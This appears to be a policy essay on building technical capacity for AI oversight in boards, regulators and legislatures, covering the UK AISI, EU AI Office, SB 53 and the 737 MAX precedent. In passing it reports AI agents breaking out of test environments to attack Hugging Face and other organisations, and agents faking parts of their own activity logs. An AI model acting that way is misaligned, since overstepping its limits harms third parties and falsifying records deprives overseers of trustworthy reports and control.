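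A committee established by law can still be weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues. The committee kept its statutory duties because only Congress can remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI could end their arrangements with evaluators far more easily.

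### AI models as advisers

Directors given a safety report hundreds of pages long may well ask an AI model to read it for them. Evaluators already use models in their work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens to run its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly with auditors.

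Using a model from the company under review creates an obvious conflict of interest, even if nobody at the company tampers with it. If the company's training gave its models a blind spot, a model from the same family may fail to notice it in the report. Confidentiality makes the conflict harder to avoid, because a developer will object if its directors upload an unredacted safety report to a competitor's system. A board could instead run a model whose weights are public on a computer it controls, although the best such models are some months behind.

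A board can most safely use an AI model for tasks whose results a director can check against the report, such as listing every test with a sample smaller than 100 or every difference from last year's report. Asking the model whether the evidence justifies a release is riskier, because the director can't check the answer and may not know how often the model is wrong. The board can roughly estimate how often by trying the model on old reports with known gaps.

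### What a body has to do for itself

Even the best advisers answer only the questions they are asked. In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that had appeared to work in one trial and failed in another. When the agency asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug by a different route, because it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, and three members resigned after the approval.

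The wording of a question can matter just as much to a board. If it asks an evaluator "Is this model safe to release?", it will tend to get a general opinion. It is more likely to get an answer it can act on by asking "Which dangerous abilities could these tests have missed, and what would it take to find out?" Directors need evaluative competence to write questions like the second one, or at least help from an adviser with no stake in the release.

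The body also can't fully delegate the choice of an adviser, because it would still have to choose who advises on that choice. Overestimating an adviser's reliability can do more harm than having no adviser. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Directors can ask a candidate for an earlier assessment that a second team has reproduced.

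Directors can easily miss risks that no outside assessor examines, because no report covers them. OpenAI helped to set the scope of its own scrutiny. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles that the company published for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A director can compare such a scope with an independent list. Brundage and colleagues name four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The first embedded assessments at OpenAI deal mainly with unintended behaviour. Other outsiders may cover the rest, but the director should be able to name an assessor for each category, and ask management about any category without one.

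The oversight body must also decide how to act on an evaluator's findings. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold is useful only if someone with authority decides whether it calls for new safeguards. Before the evaluator reports, directors can agree which findings would delay a release and which would require another test. Within 30 days of the report, they can respond to each recommendation in writing, explain any rejections, and send the response to both the evaluator and management.

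## Staffing a regulator

A regulator has a harder job than a board that can choose an evaluator and wait for its findings. It has to deal with every developer in its jurisdiction, including any unwilling to cooperate, and defend its decisions in court. It can use outside experts for many of the skills this requires, but it needs enough staff of its own to notice when a company's account is wrong.

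### Five jobs and the people they need

Most of the work falls into five jobs, and each needs different people.

| Job | Who does it | Competence needed | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Case officers, with a specialist on call | AI literacy to log a report, evaluative competence to spot an urgent one | Very little |
| Checking reports | Specialists in each area of risk | Evaluative | Review the hardest cases |
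| Running tests | Machine-learning engineers, biologists, security testers | Practitioner | Most of the testing, if staff can specify it and judge the results |
| Investigating incidents | Security engineers, investigators, lawyers | Practitioner and legal | Add people quickly, under contracts signed in advance |
| Imposing penalties | Lawyers and economists | AI literacy, with an expert to explain the evidence | Give expert testimony |

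Receiving reports is mostly clerical work, but some reports need a specialist. Even OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the security alert of 27 June. A state official who received a short notice of the same alert would probably just file it, unless a specialist read it that day.

Investigations need the most hands-on skill. OpenAI itself took until late August to work through the agents' messages and files from the Hugging Face incident. Public investigators who couldn't search those records themselves would have to start from OpenAI's summary and could do little more than check it for contradictions.

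Testing can itself be hazardous, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5 shows that public testers need to know how to contain a model as well as measure it.

By a rough calculation, this work requires 20 full-time specialists, not counting lawyers and managers. Suppose twelve developers each release four major models a year. If two specialists spend three weeks on each model's safety report, the reports take 288 person-weeks. Testing a third of the models, with six people for four weeks each time, adds 384. Two serious investigations a year, each occupying eight people for thirteen weeks, add 208. The total is 880 person-weeks a year, or 20 specialists working 44 weeks each.

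The inputs are guesses, and real demand would come in bursts. A biologist can't fill in for a security engineer when two incidents happen in the same month. But even three times as many people would make a small agency by government standards.

### What the aviation regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own checkers, in a unit that grew to about 1,500 people. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

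The FAA could hardly have taken all this work back. Its acting head told senators in March 2019 that doing so would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency had to choose which checks to keep, and to choose well it had to know which parts of the aircraft were dangerous.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. In the first design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could now set it off repeatedly, as happened in both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

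The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but the certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which made it look minor. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

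In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A House committee found that several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA inside the company knew of this test and never told the agency.

Official inquiries reached different verdicts on the delegation system.

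| Inquiry | Conclusion about the FAA |
|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators | Staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate; there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing FAA work |
| Special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, January 2020 | The agency had followed its procedures, and delegation was sound but could be better |
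| House Transportation Committee's majority staff, September 2020 | Oversight was "grossly insufficient", and managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour |
| Inspector general, February 2021 | Weak procedures left the agency with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, which lasted until after the first crash |

The special committee was asked to review procedures, not to investigate the crashes, so its more favourable verdict is weaker evidence of what went wrong. The other three inquiries largely agree that the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which features mattered, and that the responsible engineers were not involved enough in the design to notice when the answer changed.

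More technical knowledge would not have been enough to prevent the second 737 MAX crash. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash killed 157 people before the fix was ready. The agency's specialists had recognised the danger, but its managers misjudged how well a warning would protect passengers in the meantime.

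In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule that reopens an earlier review after any significant change to a model or its safeguards, even if the developer considers the change minor. The regulator would also need someone to bring together what its staff know. The FAA's flight-test staff had the missing fact about MCAS, much as some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before anyone grasped its importance.

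### Staff, pay and turnover at the AI bodies

The governments now overseeing frontier AI have very unequal resources, and those with the best testers don't have the strongest powers.

| Body | People and money | What it can make developers do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Nothing; developers share models voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Nothing; it tests models under voluntary agreements |
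| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work; a panel of up to 60 outside scientists | Provide documents and access to models, and pay fines |
| California | Lawyers in the Attorney General's office; emergency-services officials who receive incident reports | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, pay civil penalties |
| New York | A new office in the department that regulates banks and insurers, with duties from January 2027 | Much the same as California |

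The figures for Britain come from the AI Security Institute itself. They predate October, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

To hire quickly, the institute needed a faster recruitment process as well as money. Civil service rules normally require open competition for each post, while AI specialists are used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution the Commission piloted with the institute, which was to approve whole classes of appointment in advance. In return, candidates had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report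 regularly on whom it hired. Other public bodies now use the same method.

The institute also got around government pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. Most offers for technical posts in September 2026 were between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. At the top level, base pay is £74,605 and the allowance makes up nearly half of the salary. A senior researcher's pay is therefore fairly close to the £174,000 that the government offered a director general for AI, as reported in Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, but still much less than developers pay. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000, before any shares.

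In its advertisement for the director general, the government said it was not looking for "the most technical person in the room". Leaving the technical work to experts is sensible if the person appointed can tell which of them to believe.

Fast hiring reduces continuity. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a temporary appointment for 24 months. If every specialist stayed for two years, a team of 100 would have to recruit 50 people a year to stay the same size. Some will stay longer, but a regulator that spends two years investigating a company could lose the people who understand the case before it ends.

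The institute has also changed leaders often. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director who had joined from DeepMind gave family reasons for moving back to California and called the institute a favourite job. Not every departure is a sign of trouble, but a small organisation loses a lot of knowledge each time.

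Even a well-staffed institute can't test a model without access to it. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. A delay that long could easily use up all the time available for testing before a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand a model, and that giving it one would take legislation.

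CAISI's leadership has been even less stable. Elizabeth Kelly, who led its predecessor, left in February 2025. Chris Fall resigned without public explanation in July 2026, after three months as head of CAISI (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Three months is barely enough time for a head to hire a specialist, let alone decide what the organisation should test.

Meanwhile, the US government has intervened by other means. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government had the power to stop a release, but outsiders know much less about whether its specialists had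 found the models dangerous or what evidence persuaded officials to change their minds.

The states have legal powers but no laboratory, the reverse of Britain's position. California and New York do not appear to have announced teams that could test a frontier model. They may not need one for much of their work, because lawyers can tell whether a company published its framework or reported an incident on time. But they will need specialists to tell whether a report is misleading. California will also soon designate the private organisations that verify AI risks, and officials there can't do that well without judging how good the organisations' tests are.

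### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In a similar incident at Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies at first gave the Office documents voluntarily. Officials judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Office evidently has people who know enough about such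 documents to see what was missing.

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or in January if the decision slips (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the companies requests and is assessing their replies. An investigation opened in December would start about five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, and frontier developers often replace a model in less time than that.

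The biggest obstacle may be legal. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Stanciuc reports that some of Bloomberg's sources take the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's position on the OpenAI incident looks a little stronger than the exemption suggests, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. Engineers at the AI Office can't settle what the exemption means, but its lawyers will need them to explain which model did what.

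If the cases go ahead, technical evidence will matter more. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A company with sales of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, so it could justify spending heavily on experts to dispute the findings. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, including members of its scientific panel, and the panel can formally alert the Office to a serious risk. But panel members have other jobs, so the Office's own staff have to frame the questions, keep the evidence in order and still be there when a court hears the appeal.

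The Office's total of more than 125 staff overstates its capacity for this, because the staff also work on research funding, innovation policy and the rest of the AI Act. In the Office's original structure, only one of five units was devoted to AI safety.

### Hiring from the companies

Most people who know how to build a frontier model learned at a developer, so public bodies have little choice but to recruit there. This brings in expertise but risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

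AISI is the best evidence for the benefits of technical expertise. Jade Leung, its longtime technology chief and now its vice-chair, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but that count comes from its parent department's annual report, so the government is partly assessing its own work. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators have also adopted Inspect, the institute's testing software, which is better evidence because they chose to use it.

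People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter the Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. Nobody has shown that Clifford favoured Anthropic, and ARIA is not a regulator. But a country that allows this for the chair of a public agency can't be very strict about conflicts of interest among its AI model testers.

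Research on other regulators is mixed on whether the prospect of a private job makes staff lenient. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that US banking regulators moved to private jobs more often when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks hire them for their knowledge of complicated rules, which gives regulators no reason to be lenient. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases harder. The exceptions included lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC.

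Patent examiners are a more worrying case. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. An examiner has wide discretion over an application from one identifiable firm, and few people will look at the application again. A tester who decides whether a developer's model needs more scrutiny is in a similar position, with far fewer possible employers. Two people from different backgrounds should therefore sign each important finding, and the regulator should keep the draft so that a later reviewer can see who, if anyone, softened it.

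Recusal protects a regulator's independence but deprives it of some expertise. Christiano is right to recuse himself from model evaluations in his government post, but as a result the government can't use one of the world's leading specialists for the work he knows best.

A long ban on returning to industry would also deter recruits, because few researchers would accept a two-year contract followed by two years without a job. It seems better to bar new recruits from working on a former employer's models for a year or two, make them sell any shares, and pay them during a shorter break before they join a developer. These measures would do little about recruits' existing sympathies. Someone who spent five years at OpenAI may sincerely share the company's view of which risks matter, and the remedy is to hire some people from universities, security agencies and other safety-critical industries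 as well.

Governments can come to depend on developers for more than staff. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab won't regulate anyone, and the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. But ministers who rely on these credits may hesitate to give AISI the power to demand models from the same two companies.

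### Proposals for a new regulator

No oversight body yet has both testers like Britain's and powers like the EU's. Several proposals in the second half of 2026 aimed for something closer to that combination in the United States.

| Proposal | Who would do the technical work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, July | A new standards body, which industry would fund | Review of models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntary and later a condition of release in the United States |
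| Council on Foreign Relations, July | The same kind of body, but with standards, testing tools and evaluation kept separate | Reliable access to models, in place of access at each company's discretion |
| Dario Amodei, November | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | Mandatory risk assessments; government power to block risky training |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart, December | A permanent public agency that Congress would create | Enforceable rules on testing and transparency, and also on competition and data |

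Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers at the industry's expense, under SEC supervision. An industry-funded body could pay more than a government can, which would ease the shortage of specialists. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

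Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, so a review could include more than a handful of tests. But like OpenAI's safety committee, the body would not see models built purely for research.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a public agency, the SEC, approves what it does. AI has no such laws or agency. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. If they are right, an industry body for AI can supply technical staff, but the public agency overseeing it would still need its own specialists who know enough to overrule it.

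The Council on Foreign Relations accepts the FINRA model as a possible starting point and focuses on its design. FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry, but their interests can shift over time until they provide little check. The Council therefore doesn't want AI companies to fund the setting of standards that define a safe model, though they could fund shared testing tools. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model, unlike a stockbrokers' regulator, would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so it would need excellent security staff before it tested anything. Two of the three experts who wrote the critique have direct experience of both problems, having advised the government on AI at the National Security Agency and at the standards institute that houses CAISI.

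Amodei's plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applies earlier in development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face incident, but it would require more of the regulator than any of the other plans. Officials would have to judge the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts that the developer's own researchers often get wrong. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The accusation is reasonable, because large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, but the rules would also apply to Anthropic and could delay its models.

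The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would have the firmest legal basis and the widest remit. That breadth could be a weakness for frontier AI, because an agency that also handles competition and data protection may mostly hire lawyers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommended a narrower British regulator for the most advanced AI, which would apply flexible principles instead of detailed rules. Principles go out of date more slowly than rules, but staff have to decide what they mean for each new model, so the regulator needs more evaluative competence.

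Any of these bodies would take years to reach full strength, and would probably recruit from the same few hundred people as AISI, METR and the developers. Congress could start sooner by giving CAISI a legal right to test models, a secure budget for several years and the hiring rules that worked in Britain. The specialists CAISI trained could then move into a permanent regulator.

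## Writing laws without technical training

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gives it, and much of what legislators decide isn't technical. They choose which harms justify a law, which companies must obey it, who has to prove what, and who may stop a company. An engineer has no special authority on these questions. Legislators can leave other matters to specialists, such as how to run a capability evaluation or which safeguards suit a particular model.

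Definitions are harder to assign to either legislators or technical experts. Deciding how bad an accident must be before a company has to report it is a value judgement, but the wording also has to fit the ways AI systems go wrong. California's legislators had expert help with their law, but its definition of an incident still did not cover the first major one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed both chambers in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and was much stricter than the later law, SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen lists the requirements that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical",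 according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing, and he convened a working group to provide one. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who later joined Anthropic's trust.

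The group published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for others to check. Legislators then rewrote Wiener's second bill, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations, though not all of them.

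| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| More disclosure about safety practices and tests | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees; a late amendment removed contractors |
| A system for reporting incidents | Developers report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
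| Assessment by outsiders | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no audit is compulsory |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | The statute fixes the thresholds; a state department can recommend changes from 2027 |

Legislators weakened the "verify" half the most. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. The California Legislature's later analysis shows that the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators had good technical advice and set some of it aside to win votes, not because they misunderstood the report.

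### Putting a number in the statute

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from. By that estimate, the law would not cover a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens (about 9 × 10²⁵ operations), but would cover the same model trained on 40 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁶).

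Legislators need to understand that computation is only a rough proxy for danger and that it goes out of date, though they don't need to do this calculation themselves. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a January 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about an eighth of the computation in January 2028, and the law would not cover the new model. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses after training, for example when hundreds of agents work on one task.

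WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that California's 10²⁶ threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is ten times the EU's. The order used the number as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could set better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California then put the same number into a statute, which only another statute can change.

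A second threshold has a gap that someone without technical training could find. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products could train a frontier model without being subject to those duties.

When a law uses a numerical threshold, companies know in advance whether it covers them, and a court can settle a dispute with records instead of competing experts. Thresholds work much better for deciding who has to comply than for deciding which models are safe.

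### Making developers follow their own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves the content of safety rules to the companies. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, such as how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and manages risks from using models internally, and requires the developer to comply with what it wrote. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this method because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

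Legislators need relatively little technical knowledge to write a law like California's AI safety law, and outsiders can help to enforce it. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and alleged that it had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is true, checking it mainly involves comparing OpenAI's commitment with what the company has published on its website.

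SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard. A company that promises a specific test can break the law by skipping it, but a company that promises only "appropriate testing" is much harder to catch in a violation. Developers can also weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition alone could explain these changes, but the law did not prevent them.

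A developer can fix a bad framework in a day if it wants to. If it doesn't, the legislature has to pass a new law specifying what a framework must contain.

### Leaving the detail to an agency

Legislators who delegate technical rules to an agency need to know more about institutions than about models. They set the goal and the limits, and must judge whether the agency will have the staff, money and independence to write those rules. An agency without specialists may copy rules that the industry suggests.

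California largely avoided this method. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how the Attorney General's power to write rules became a duty for the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, but it gives a new state office some power to write rules and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

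Agencies can usually correct a mistake faster than legislatures, though a new administration can weaken good rules just as fast. Courts can also intervene, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wanted a federal agency to decide what counts as a frontier model, Congress would be safer saying so explicitly.

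A sensible law would probably combine the methods. Legislators could write the duties and the harms into the statute, let an agency move the computation threshold within stated limits, and set the minimum commitments that frameworks must include.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months. A state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

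The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or an injury. Another requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused far less harm than that.

The remaining definition is less clear-cut. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That exclusion may not cover OpenAI's test, although KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow could still be right, because someone would have to show that the episode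 materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That judgement takes evaluative competence, and under the law the developer makes it first.

Legislators could have found the larger problem without technical training. They could have asked engineers and security staff for a dozen imaginary accidents and checked how the draft would apply to each one. For example, if an AI agent breaks into another company and nobody is hurt, the developer plainly doesn't have to tell the state under most of SB 53's definitions. A committee could then have decided whether it wanted to hear about near misses.

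Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the bill covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. But lawyers could have argued over "demonstrably". Wiener was also defending his own bill while running for Congress.

Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but updating it takes time. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, about eighteen months after the hack. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident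 reporting. SB 1047 had contained versions of most of these. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

Much older laws turned out to be easier to use. On 16 November the Attorney General sued OpenAI for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, a concept that has been in California's civil code since 1872. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking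 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Broad laws can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, which is a good reason to keep them. But companies can't tell in advance what these laws require, and a court may take years to decide. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the habit of relying on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt".

### How implementation is going

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy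 committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The study discloses that Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works for Anthropic, that Dean Ball, one of its advisers, now works for OpenAI, and that another writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Singer and Cuéllar also helped to write the 2025 report, so they are partly assessing their own design. This makes their criticisms of the law more convincing and their support for the "trust but verify" approach less so.

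### Experts who work for the legislature

California's working group took nine months to report. The US Congress once had its own permanent experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. By the end, the office had about 200 staff, including temporary ones, and cost about $22 million a year. It produced roughly 750 studies under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties.

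The Office of Technology Assessment's 1983 study of lie detectors dealt with a problem much like those raised by AI evaluations. The Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs on many more federal employees, and a House committee asked the office whether they worked. The office found some evidence that polygraphs helped in investigations of particular crimes, but said the research didn't establish that they could screen employees in general. Lawmakers drew on the study in debating a 1988 law that stopped most private employers from using the tests. They didn't need to understand physiology because advisers with no stake in the answer could tell them what the tests proved.

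The office's supporters also credited it with saving $368 million by criticising a government plan to buy computers. That amount would have funded the office for about 17 years, although the estimate holds only if nobody else would have stopped the plan.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they began with Congress's own budget. Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment's studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it doubted that Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Slowness would be a more serious objection today, since developers could release several generations of models during an eighteen-month study. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

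The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has taken over part of the job. It set up a science and technology team of 49 people in 2019 and more than doubled it within a few years. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is much smaller and is best known for four-page briefings that outside experts review. Short briefings suit a fast-moving subject and can give members AI literacy, but they rarely have enough detail to settle whether a disputed test was any good.

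Legislators can also borrow specialists for a year or so. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016. Fellows can read a draft bill the day it arrives, which outside panels can't. But members of Congress should ask who pays them. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding AI fellows in Congress through another organisation.

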